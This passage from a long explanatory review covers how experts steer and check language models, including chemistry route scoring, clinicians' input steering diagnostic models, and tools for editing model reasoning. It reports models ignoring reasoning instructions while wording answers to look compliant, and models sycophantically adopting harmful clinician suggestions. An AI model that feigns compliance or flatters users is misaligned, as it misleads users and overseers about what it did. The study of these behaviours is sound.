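By the same arithmetic, a model that ignored the instruction and always chose the suitable reasoning would score about 33% on compliance. Among individual models, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest compliance rate, at 65.1%, and OLMo-3-7B the lowest, at 39%. Size did not predict compliance. The larger Llama model complied less than the smaller one, while in two other families the larger model complied more.

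Ignoring instructions often helped the user. On the logic puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash answered 87% correctly when it ignored an unsuitable instruction and 42% when it followed one. A hospital that pastes the wrong template into its software might prefer a model that ignores it. But users can't tell from the outside which instructions the model will treat as mistakes, and an expert may have a good reason for an unusual request.

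On the number sequences, the same model was right about 90% of the time whether or not it followed the instruction, so a correct answer there doesn't show whether it did. The model may have solved the problem in its own way, or recognised the answer and written the requested kind of argument around it. Tan and colleagues think that models often fall back on what they learned in training, and that larger models do so more.

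A model's wording can also give a false impression of the kind of reasoning it used. Researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to use abduction on a puzzle about whether the city of Missoula is in Montana. The model wrote that it would look for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", using the prompt's own terms. It then found a premise stating that Missoula is in Montana and drew the obvious conclusion, which is deduction. A search for abductive vocabulary would have counted this response as following the instruction.

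Tan and colleagues interpret such cases as a model hiding its real reasoning while appearing to comply, but a model is likely to repeat phrases it has just read even if it is hiding nothing. They do have good evidence that the models registered the instruction. They could identify the requested kind of reasoning almost perfectly from the activations of the open-weight models, even when the response did not follow the instruction. Restating an instruction more clearly may therefore achieve little, although altering the activations did raise compliance.

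### Chemists who describe a synthesis in words

Chemists plan how to make a complicated molecule by working backwards, repeatedly splitting it into simpler pieces until they reach chemicals they can buy. Software can generate thousands of these synthesis routes, but a chemist usually has a strategy in mind, such as building a particular ring early. In older programs, chemists could specify such preferences only through cumbersome filters.

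*Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* (Bran, Neukomm and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets chemists write their synthesis strategy in plain language. An established program, AiZynthFinder, generates the routes instead of a language model, because language models often made errors when writing chemical structures. Software turns each route into text. The language model then compares the text with the chemist's request, explains its judgement and gives a score. The chemist sees the highest-scoring routes first. This resembles the image experiment in which people chose among options, except that the model does the first round of choosing.

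The test used 13 requests, among them "Early imidazole ring formation" and "No ring formation reaction". For each request, the researchers wrote a script that scored how well a route met it. The script for early ring formation finds the reaction that forms the ring and gives a higher score the further that reaction is from the finished product. If no reaction forms the ring, the route gets the minimum score. The researchers then measured how closely the model's scores followed the scripts' scores.

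Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, while GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance, even on short routes. On the hardest target, with routes of up to 50 reactions, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had any success at picking out suitable routes, and it was still far from reliable. Models tended to discuss several reactions as a group and so missed details in individual steps. They also lost track of where in the route a reaction took place, so they could not judge whether it came early or late, as the request required. Bran and colleagues attribute some of these failures to training that favours short and optimistic responses.

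Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored ten published routes to strychnine, a notoriously difficult molecule to synthesize, against a description of one strategy. It gave a high score to Woodward's classic synthesis, which matched the description. In a related task, models judged single steps in a reaction mechanism, and some first received an expert's written account of the mechanism. The account helped the weaker models most, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already did well without it, gained less.

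A journal version followed in April 2026, with the system now named Synthegy. EPFL's *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step* reports a double-blind study in which 36 chemists made 368 valid evaluations and agreed with the system 71.2% of the time on average. Chemists don't always agree with one another about such routes, and how good that figure is depends on how often they do.

A high score means that a route fits the request, but the reactions may still fail in the lab. The scripts also tested only the model's scores, not its explanations, so a model could score a route correctly for a bad reason. Still, unlike most prompts, the instruction refers to something in the output that a program or a chemist can find. This advantage remains when the model proposes the reactions itself, as in the system that *Synthelite* (2025) describes, which chemists can redirect with written prompts.

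Armstrong, Jončev and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of the scripts in *SynthStrategy* by having language models write and refine a library of 1,076 short programs, each of which tests whether a route follows a certain strategy. When a chemist describes a route, a model translates the description into a combination of these tests. On 55 descriptions, strict tests for named reactions, rings and chemical groups put the right route first 60.0% of the time. Matching descriptions to programs by similarity of wording alone did so 3.6% of the time.

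Strict tests can be wrong too, particularly when a model wrote them. Armstrong and colleagues ran each test program on the route that had inspired it. This catches crashes and obvious misses, but not a test that is too lenient on other routes.

### Writing an instruction that someone can check

A user should ask for something that will be visible in the output, and should decide what would count as failure before reading it. The examples in this table are invented.

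| Hard to check | Easier to check | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Consider the alternatives carefully." | "Name three other conditions and, for each, a finding in the notes that counts against it." | Look up each finding in the notes |
| "Plan an efficient synthesis." | "Form the imidazole ring in the first third of the steps." | Find the step and count |
| "Shorten this discharge summary." | "Cut this to 150 words and keep every drug and dose." | Compare the drug lists before and after |

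The request about the discharge summary specifies what must stay the same. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that such a warning will not reliably prevent side effects, but the person checking the output can use it to see where to look. A diagnosis that a doctor mentions in passing needs the same care, because the model may treat it as an instruction.

For long cases, the instructions should ask the model to check each item separately. A model that grouped reactions together in a 50-step synthesis may do the same with 50 laboratory results, and a general statement that it reviewed them all is weak evidence that it did. If the model has to write a line on each result, a reader can see when one is missing.

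Some instructions concern the reasoning itself, and counting can't show whether the model followed them. Instead, a second reader who hasn't seen the instruction can describe the reasoning. Tan and colleagues used a judge model this way, asking it, "What type of reasoning is the following process?" Its classifications matched those of human annotators 89% of the time. Agreement was lower when they gave the judge a list of options with definitions. Even a correct classification applies only to the written reasoning.

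If an output fails the check, it is reasonable to reword the prompt once or twice. After that, Vafa and colleagues' experiments suggest that asking for several outputs and keeping one that passes works better than further rewording. A prompt that produced nineteen failures before one passing answer will probably fail on the next case too.

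## Sharing a clinician's own diagnosis with the model

A clinician often has a diagnosis in mind before she consults a model. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, and nine described using a model to check an assessment they had already made. One said that, having thought about the case beforehand, they "really just want it confirmed". Asking a model to confirm a diagnosis normally requires naming it, and the name becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its answer.

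Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, use the term content steering for cases where the model presents a clinician's suggestions as part of its own analysis when it would not have produced them alone. This differs from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. A doctor can recognize open agreement and discount it, but she may mistake her own idea on the model's list for an independent second opinion.

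### How the clinician's list changes the model's list

Lopez and colleagues used 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are published accounts of difficult diagnoses. They cut each one off before the doctors began to discuss it. They then tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned. Each configuration answered each case 20 times in each of three conditions:

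- The model received the case alone.
- The model also received expert input, which was a differential diagnosis containing the right answer and a set of sensible next steps.
- The model received misleading input instead. The right answer was missing from the differential, and the next steps were ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly propose.

The model was instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, but it did so only in part. The share of answers containing at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% when the model worked alone to 93.5% when it had seen the expert's list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

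| Input | Average change in how often the model listed the right diagnosis | Range across configurations | Configurations with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | +20.4 points | +9.2 (Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning) to +44.2 (Qwen3 without reasoning) | 21 of 21 |
| Misleading | −5.4 points | +0.2 (Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning) to −29.8 (GPT-4o) | 14 of 21 |

The average gain is almost four times the average loss, but that does not show that sharing a diagnosis usually helps. The gain comes from cases where the right answer was on the expert's list, so a model could improve its score by copying. Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. A clinician whose list already contains the right diagnosis also learns little from seeing it again, though she may benefit from a better ranking, since expert input put the right diagnosis first more often in all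 21 configurations. The loss affects clinicians who have missed the diagnosis, who most need an independent list.

The misleading differential left out the right diagnosis but did not argue against it. Lists from real doctors sometimes lowered accuracy far more. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists that doctors had written during an earlier trial, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). On one of the six cases, GPT-4o named the right diagnosis 90.0% of the time alone and 2.2% of the time after reading lists from doctors who had missed it. On three other cases, it named the right diagnosis every time, with or without such lists.

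More reasoning reduced the loss in some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern. The published cases may also have been in some models' training data. That would have helped those models keep the right diagnosis, so the true losses could be larger.

### Harmful next steps

Clinicians rated the misleading next steps on a World Health Organization scale of harm and found that 246 of the steps could have hurt a patient. The table gives the share of these steps that appeared in at least one of a model's 20 answers.

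| Possible harm | Average of 21 configurations | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 32.1% | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

In 14 of the 21 configurations, the rate fell steadily as the harm became more serious. The bottom row is based on few examples, since the percentages are consistent with a total of 27 steps.

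These rates overstate the danger of a single consultation, because a step that appeared in one of 20 answers counts as much as a step that appeared in all of them. They also include steps that a model would have recommended without the clinician's input. Misleading input raised GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps by 34.2 percentage points compared with its answers to the case alone, but raised Gemini 3 Pro's by no more than 0.51. The clinician's input therefore explains a great deal of GPT-4o's overlap and almost none of Gemini 3 Pro's. A hospital choosing between the models would want both the overall rates and these increases, since a bad recommendation can hurt a patient whatever its source.

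### Corrigibility and resilience

Doctors also argue with models. In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues took answers whose differential included the right diagnosis and asked the model to choose one diagnosis from its list. If it chose wrongly, a clinician's message argued for the right one. If it chose correctly, the message argued for a plausible wrong one. This gives two measures:

$$c = P(\text{model switches to the right diagnosis} \mid \text{initially wrong, sound argument})$$

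$$s = P(\text{model keeps the right diagnosis} \mid \text{initially right, misleading argument})$$

A model that judged every argument correctly would score 100% on both corrigibility ($c$) and resilience ($s$). A model that changed its answer equally often in response to good and bad arguments would have $c = 1 - s$, so any gain in corrigibility would lower its resilience by the same amount. Most real models did better than this second model, but those with high corrigibility frequently had low resilience. In the GPT-5 family, more reasoning cut corrigibility from 86.4% to 26.3% and raised resilience from 54.3% to 93.8%.

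The two measures also determine how much a doctor can learn from the model's reaction. Suppose she and the model disagree and one of them is right. The odds that she is right are multiplied by $c/(1-s)$ if the model switches to her diagnosis, and by $(1-c)/s$ if it keeps its own. The last two columns apply these formulas to the published rates.

| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience | Factor if the model switches | Factor if it does not |
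|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 1.03 | 0 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 1.9 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 4.2 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 1.8 | 0.94 |

A doctor learns almost nothing about whether her diagnosis is right when GPT-4o switches to it. With GPT-5, a switch is stronger evidence that the diagnosis is right if reasoning is on, while a refusal to switch is stronger evidence that it is wrong if reasoning is off. The comparison between settings is rough because the cases GPT-5 still gets wrong after reasoning may be harder, with correct diagnoses that look less convincing.

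In 20 of the 21 configurations, models gave up a right answer more often for a plausible alternative than for one that the case contradicted or that no expert would have listed. The effect of giving reasons was less consistent. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned the right diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the message gave supporting reasons and in 16.5% when it only asserted the wrong diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning it in 42.9% of cases with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that it may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, but they did not test this explanation. With some models, a doctor who mentions a wrong hunch without defending it may therefore mislead the model more often than one who argues for it.

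### When a pliable model helps

An invented example shows what the trade-off could mean in practice. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 cases right at first. Let $r$ be the share of its 40 errors that the clinician challenges with a sound argument, and $q$ the share of its 60 right answers that she wrongly challenges. With GPT-5's rates, the net gain in right answers is

$$\text{pliable setting (no reasoning)} = 40(0.864)r - 60(0.457)q \approx 34.6r - 27.4q$$

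$$\text{stubborn setting (more reasoning)} = 40(0.263)r - 60(0.062)q \approx 10.5r - 3.7q$$

The pliable setting does better than the stubborn one when $r$ exceeds about $0.99q$, or roughly when she challenges errors at least as often as right answers. If she challenges half of the errors and a fifth of the right answers, the pliable setting gains 11.8 cases and the stubborn one gains 4.5. If she challenges a fifth of the errors and half of the right answers, the pliable setting loses 6.8 cases and the stubborn one gains 0.2.

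The threshold depends on the model's initial accuracy. If both settings began with 80 right answers, $r$ would have to exceed about $2.6q$, because the model would have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. Resilience therefore becomes more valuable as models improve.

The example also makes the pliable setting look better than it should, because it starts both settings with the same number of right answers. GPT-5 put the right diagnosis first in 43.9% of answers at minimal reasoning and 58.0% at low reasoning. If the stubborn setting started with a similar lead of 14 cases, it would finish with about 76 right answers in the more favourable scenario, compared with about 72 for the pliable one.

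Finally, the sums count the model's answers, not the clinician's decisions. A doctor with a sound argument for the right diagnosis can act on it even if the model disagrees, but when she is wrong, the model's disagreement may be her only warning. A doctor who makes the final decision herself therefore has a reason to prefer resilience, even where the pliable setting scores higher in the sums.

### Tests of newer models

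Newer models have replaced all eight that Lopez and colleagues tested. Two studies from autumn 2026 examine parts of the same problem, but neither repeats their whole design.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 1,391 cases. A simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any clinical information. When that diagnosis was close to the right one, the models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average, with rates of 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations. The older Gemma-3-27B did so in 50.0%.

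Suggesting a diagnosis to a model can do damage even when the model doesn't adopt it. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, usually to a third diagnosis that the patient had not mentioned. A doctor who checks only whether the model has adopted her own diagnosis would miss the changes to a third one.

Repeated pressure could also make a resilient model look worse. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) counts a case as a failure if an initially correct model gives a wrong diagnosis at any turn. If every challenge had the same independent effect, a model with 93.8% resilience would keep its correct diagnosis through three challenges in only 83% of cases. That estimate is probably too low, because Manoranjan and colleagues found that most changes came at the first challenge.

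Patients may also influence a model less than doctors do. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 1,035 cases, then presented the same wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' version, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one in 30.9% of all cases after hearing from clinicians and in 1.2% after hearing from neighbours. The suggested diagnosis accounted for 97.2% of the wrong diagnoses it adopted after the clinicians' advice.

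The two versions differed in more than the source, so Fang and colleagues ran a control on GPT-5-mini in which only the description of the source changed. Accuracy was 64.9% when the source was described as a clinician and 71.8% when it was described as a lay person. Professional status therefore did affect that model's accuracy, but by less than the headline range suggests. Most of the seven models were also small, and GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the accuracy of the best current models would change.

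The findings on medical training seem to conflict. Fang and colleagues found the largest differences between clinicians and neighbours in medical models, while Manoranjan and colleagues found that MedGemma changed its diagnosis less often than Gemma, the general model it was built from. Both findings could be true if medical training makes a model less responsive to patients and more responsive to doctors. Testing this would require trying both kinds of speaker on the same pair of models.

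### Who should go first

The most direct remedy is to get the model's answer before telling it what the doctor suspects. Everett and colleagues tested both orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. In one group, doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, then pasted them into the model with the case.

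Doctors scored 85% when the model answered first and 82% when it answered second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This was a secondary outcome, so the trial gives only modest support to asking the model first.

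The evidence of steering was clearer. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), quotes the instruction to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". The researchers examined 58 cases, half from each group. The model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had read them, and in 3% when it had not. The comparison was small and the researchers planned it only after reading the transcripts, but the gap is very wide.

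A doctor who asks the model first may fix on its answer. Everett and colleagues point to such an effect in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool that gave its findings either at the start or after they had made a provisional decision. This effect need not cancel the benefit of AI help. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that accuracy improved substantially both when physicians consulted an AI agent after reaching their own diagnosis and when they used it while still reasoning.

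A doctor can avoid both problems by writing down her diagnosis, giving the model only the case, and then comparing her diagnosis with the model's. A few participants in the trial came close to this when they pasted in the case without their answers, against their instructions. This method takes an extra step, and the doctor has to remove any diagnosis that earlier colleagues left in the notes. She should still include everything she has observed, such as "the left calf is swollen," but hold back interpretations such as "I suspect a clot" until the model has answered.

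The risk of anchoring returns once the doctor shares her own diagnosis with the model. Lopez and colleagues warn that combining human and machine reasoning can introduce anchoring even when each began independently. The doctor should therefore keep the model's first answer and treat later revisions as part of a discussion. She should also start a new conversation for each patient.

### Telling the model that the clinician is unsure

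Sometimes a doctor has to share her view, for example when she wants the model to criticise it. Lopez and colleagues tried adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input, telling the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician, and doing both.

They tested these prompts on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Misleading input had lowered the rate at which GPT-5 listed the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and each prompt reversed the drop. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the statement of doubt raised the rate from 67.3% to 73.0%, slightly above the model's rate when it worked alone. The prompts also sharply reduced the harmful steps that recurred in more than half of a model's answers. For steps that could cause moderate harm, the share fell from 24.2% to 1.2%.

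The prompts were less effective at removing the most dangerous steps. The share of potentially fatal steps that recurred in most answers fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. In GPT-5, the share that appeared at least once was 40.7% without the prompts and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them. The prompts also did little to restore the right diagnosis to first place in GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash.

Expert input helped just as much when it came with the same statement of doubt. A hospital could therefore add that statement to every message automatically, whether or not the doctor was unsure. But the conversation would then record a doubt she may not have had, and a newer model might respond differently to the same warning in every message.

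Naming several possibilities may help too. In a control experiment by Fang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was right 59.4% of the time when the advice included only a wrong diagnosis and 82.9% when it included both the wrong and the right one. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when the advice added that only one of five clinicians supported the right diagnosis. A doctor who shares a differential should therefore leave out how many colleagues favour each diagnosis, since that number can change the model's answer without adding any clinical findings.

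Telling the model how many clinicians chose each diagnosis can help when most of them are right. When four of the five clinicians chose the right diagnosis, GPT-5-mini reached 90.0%. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a trade report on a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, also describes several clinicians' pooled views as reliable guidance for a model. A doctor working alone has no colleagues' views to pool, and if she has missed the right diagnosis, her list won't include it.

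### Keeping recommendations that recur

A third remedy is to run the same request many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the answers. Lopez and colleagues applied this filter to their 20 answers per case.

| Possible harm | Steps that appeared at least once | Steps left after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
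| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The filter also removed good advice. Of 214 helpful steps that the experts had suggested, it kept 73.1% on average and discarded 20.5%, while the models never repeated the remaining 6.4%. The loss was greatest with the Gemini models, where the filter kept only 51.4% to 55.1%. A doctor who had suggested these steps herself would still know about them. Losing useful ideas that came from the model would matter more to her, but this count does not include those.

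The reductions look larger than the benefit a doctor would notice, because she would otherwise have read one answer and not 20. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model independently repeats a harmful step in 5% of its answers. The chance that the step appears at least once in 20 answers is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The filter would almost certainly remove the step, but a doctor who read a single answer would have had only a 5% chance of seeing it. If the model repeats a step in 70% of its answers, the filter makes matters worse, because the step has about a 95% chance of appearing in more than half of the 20 answers, compared with a 70% chance of appearing in a single answer.

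Majority filtering therefore helps remove occasional errors but reinforces those the model makes consistently. After filtering, GPT-4o kept 95.8% of the helpful steps, but also 29.6% of those that could have killed the patient. When a model copies this readily, repeating the request 20 times with the doctor's suggestions included mostly reproduces those suggestions. A hospital that can afford repeated runs would do better to leave them out.

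## Correcting the reasoning while it runs

An expert who sees only the final answer can accept it, reject it or start again. Starting again is easy when the answer took a minute, but research agents can work for hours. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes a system for research on machine learning theory, puts a quick run at $2 to $10 and the most elaborate kind at $200 to $600 and four to ten hours. An expert who steps in halfway can save much of that time and money, provided they can see where the work is heading, change it, and let the system carry on. Because nobody can watch a model all day, they also need to know when to look.

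### How CLIO works

Microsoft published the CLIO system alongside its complaint about pre-baked reasoning. CLIO leaves the model unchanged and wraps it in software that calls it many times. The main tests used GPT-4.1, which has no hidden chain of thought, so the user can in principle read every step.

Three settings control the search: the number of branches $b$, the maximum depth $D$ and a confidence threshold $\tau$. The procedure in the paper by Cheng and colleagues runs as follows.

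1. The software checks the current state of the problem. If the model has solved it, or if its confidence is at least $\tau$, that line of work stops.
2. Otherwise the model proposes $b$ ways to continue, such as sub-problems or different approaches.
3. CLIO calls itself on each of these in parallel, one level deeper. Each call starts with an empty context, which keeps half-finished ideas from spilling over, and it can change its own focus or strategy.
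4. At depth $D$ the branching ends. The model tries up to $b$ continuations in turn and keeps the first that is finished or confident enough.
5. The model combines the results into an answer.

With three branches and a depth of three, up to $3^3 = 27$ lines of work can reach the deepest level. Without a limit, the system kept prompting itself to explore further and ended up with fundamentally wrong results. CLIO also guards against stopping too early by withholding the command that ends a line of work until that line has explored enough.

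In the published pseudocode, a line of reasoning that reaches the maximum depth without passing the confidence threshold returns nothing. The combined answer therefore uses only the lines for which the model rated its own confidence highly enough. A scientist looking for a mistake might well want to read the discarded lines.

For harder questions, CLIO repeats the whole procedure several times, often at different temperatures. GPT-4.1 extracts the entities and relationships from each run, and the software joins them into one graph, groups related items and has a model summarise each group. CLIO then uses the graph to answer the original question. This is meant to stop one forceful but wrong argument from deciding the answer.

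Cheng and colleagues tested CLIO on the 152 text-only biology and medicine questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard specialist questions. They compared CLIO with OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| System | Right answers out of 152 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 13 | 8.6% |
| o3, low effort | 17 | 11.2% |
| o3, high effort | 21 | 13.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with CLIO, without merging | about 22 | about 14.5% |
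| GPT-4.1 with CLIO, merged runs | 34 | 22.4% |

The fourth row follows from Microsoft's statement that recursion alone added 5.92 percentage points. Recursion therefore brought GPT-4.1 roughly level with o3 at high effort. The lead over o3 came from merging several runs. Nobody merged several runs of o3, so the comparison is stronger evidence that repeated runs help than that CLIO reasons better than a reasoning model.

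The gains were also uneven. CLIO raised the score from 0 to 8 out of 31 in general biology but lowered it from 2 to 1 out of 9 in microbiology. Scores on this test have since risen a lot, as Cheng and colleagues expected, so the table is now useful only for comparing systems built on models from early 2025.

### What the tests of CLIO say about control

According to Microsoft, scientists can set how readily CLIO flags uncertainty, edit one of its beliefs, and rerun the reasoning from a point they choose. These functions directly address the complaint, but Cheng and colleagues report no trial in which scientists corrected the system, and they leave the effect of steering it mid-run to future work. Microsoft did steer CLIO before the test by setting it up to follow the scientific method, but that is closer to writing a prompt than to correcting a mistake.

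A trial would need a comparison group. If scientists corrected 50 failed runs and 15 then succeeded, some of the 15 might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction. Vafa and colleagues found this effect with prompts, where blind rewording produced much of the improvement that people got from refining them. A fair test would restart the same runs from the same points, both with and without the correction.

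The evidence on when a person should step in is weak too. On the immunology questions, uncertainty fell over time when CLIO was right and rose when it was wrong. Cheng and colleagues regard repeated swings in uncertainty as a clear signal to bring in a person. However, the set has only eight immunology questions, and in some correct runs uncertainty also spiked sharply before it settled.

In their wider analysis, correct runs began with slightly higher uncertainty than wrong ones and their uncertainty ranged more widely, though the effect sizes were only 0.17 and 0.14. A rule that called in a scientist whenever a run began uncertainly would tend to interrupt runs that were going to succeed. The effects were larger in neuroscience, at 0.51 for how often CLIO resolved its uncertainties and 0.61 for a falling trend in uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues warn that the mix of question types could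 skew such comparisons between subfields.

They also obtained the readings by prompting a model to go through the finished reasoning, so it is unclear whether a live alarm would work as well. A laboratory that wants to use one should first test it on problems from its own field with known answers, and count how often it goes off for right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Editing a chain of thought as a tree

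Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, gave people model reasoning they could edit. Their prototype, Hippo, displays DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought as a tree, with broad topics at the top and details below. A user can add to the tree and rewrite, delete or regenerate any part of it. Hippo then sends the edited reasoning back to DeepSeek-R1, which writes a new answer.

A second model, GPT-4o, builds the tree by dividing DeepSeek-R1's text into topics and branches. It also flags places where the user might have something to add. If the chain of thought includes an open question about the user's budget, for example, Hippo stops and asks. An early version stopped at every part of the tree, which took too much of the user's attention. The later version still had to filter out near-identical questions.

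In Hippo, the user edits text that a second model, GPT-4o, has reorganised into a tree, and GPT-4o can separate a conclusion from the condition it depended on. Hippo highlights which parts of the tree match each sentence of the answer. Pang and colleagues note that these links reflect similar meaning and do not show what caused the model to write that sentence.

Sixteen people tried Hippo and a plain version that let them edit the same kind of reasoning as ordinary text. They worked on two everyday dilemmas, one about a friend who takes advantage of their hospitality and one about parents whose cognitive decline affects their finances. They rated both versions from 1 to 7.

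| Rating | Plain editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |
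| Would use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |

People felt more in control, but they were not significantly more satisfied with the answers. The result for confidence is fragile because it barely passes the usual threshold of 0.05 in a study that tested nine ratings. Greater confidence also has both benefits and drawbacks. Seven participants became more cautious about the final answer and seven became less cautious, one of them because they trusted the answer to reflect the feedback they had already given. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study could not measure whether editing improved accuracy, and Pang and colleagues do not claim that it did.

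The most useful finding for designers of such a tool may be that people seldom edited without a prompt. With the plain text, only four of the 16 participants typed in their own experiences or opinions. One said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." In Hippo, everyone responded to the questions.

Those questions have to suit the user, though. A computational neuroscientist later tried Hippo on a question about memory, and it stopped for clarification where the model had written in its chain of thought that it was fuzzy about a mechanism. The scientist did not want to give input there. Hippo had found a gap in the model's knowledge, which is different from a place where the user knows something the model needs.

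### Inserting text into the reasoning

People who run an open-weight model can also insert a sentence into its chain of thought while it is reasoning. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes how to do this at any point without retraining the model. An expert can write the sentence, or another model can derive it from a general request.

*Can We Steer Reasoning Direction by Thinking Intervention?* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing where to insert text into a model's reasoning and how to word it. The software can insert the text at a fixed stage, such as after the first paragraph, or when a chosen word appears. A pharmacist might set it to insert the patient's kidney function whenever the name of a certain drug comes up. Zhang and colleagues tried a bare statement, a version people had rewritten to match the model's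 usual phrasing, and a version the model had rewritten itself.

Their questions required several linked facts. In their example, a user asks who leads the government of the country the Volvo 850 comes from, and the insertion replaces Sweden with Italy, so the model should name Giorgia Meloni. The table gives the share of final answers that followed the inserted fact, for five of the eight models.

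| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with the best number of examples | Inserted into the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 55.8% | 63.6% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 76.5% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.4% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.5% | 79.1% | 77.7% |

Insertion helped the smallest model a great deal, but for most of the others, a prompt with good examples worked about as well and needs no special access. Insertion affected the intermediate steps more than the final answers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a stricter measure that also checks those steps rose from 70.0% to 79.2%, while the share of final answers that followed the insertion fell slightly. Correcting a step therefore does not guarantee a corrected answer, and a separate test is needed to find out whether the edited text determines the answer.

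These figures measure how readily a model follows statements inserted into its reasoning. The model that accepts Italy as the home of Volvo will probably also accept a doctor's misreading of a scan, so insertion is better suited to facts the expert has checked, such as a laboratory value, than to hunches about the diagnosis.

Inserted text can also make the record of a model's reasoning misleading. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) includes one prompt that adds a user's update on its own and another that surrounds the update with first-person sentences, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." The model never verified this, but an auditor could not tell unless the software had marked which words a person or program inserted.

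### Redirecting a model with a new message

Users of commercial models cannot edit the reasoning, but some products let them send a new message while the model is still working. *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied how small models that search for information as they reason handle such messages. In one example, while the model is finding out which team Louis Dunbar played for, the user asks how many countries that team has played in. The model should keep what it has found (the Harlem Globetrotters) and answer the new question.

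Models trained on one fixed question often failed to switch when the question changed. They retrieved the evidence for the new question but answered the old one. Thakur and colleagues call this answer-target anchoring. They added practice with random interruptions to an existing training method, Search-R1. During that practice, they deleted any answer the model gave too early so that the model could not fixate on it.

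| Model | One complete question, Search-R1 | With interruptions, Search-R1 | With interruptions, SteerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9% | 11.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.5% | 36.6% | 44.6% |

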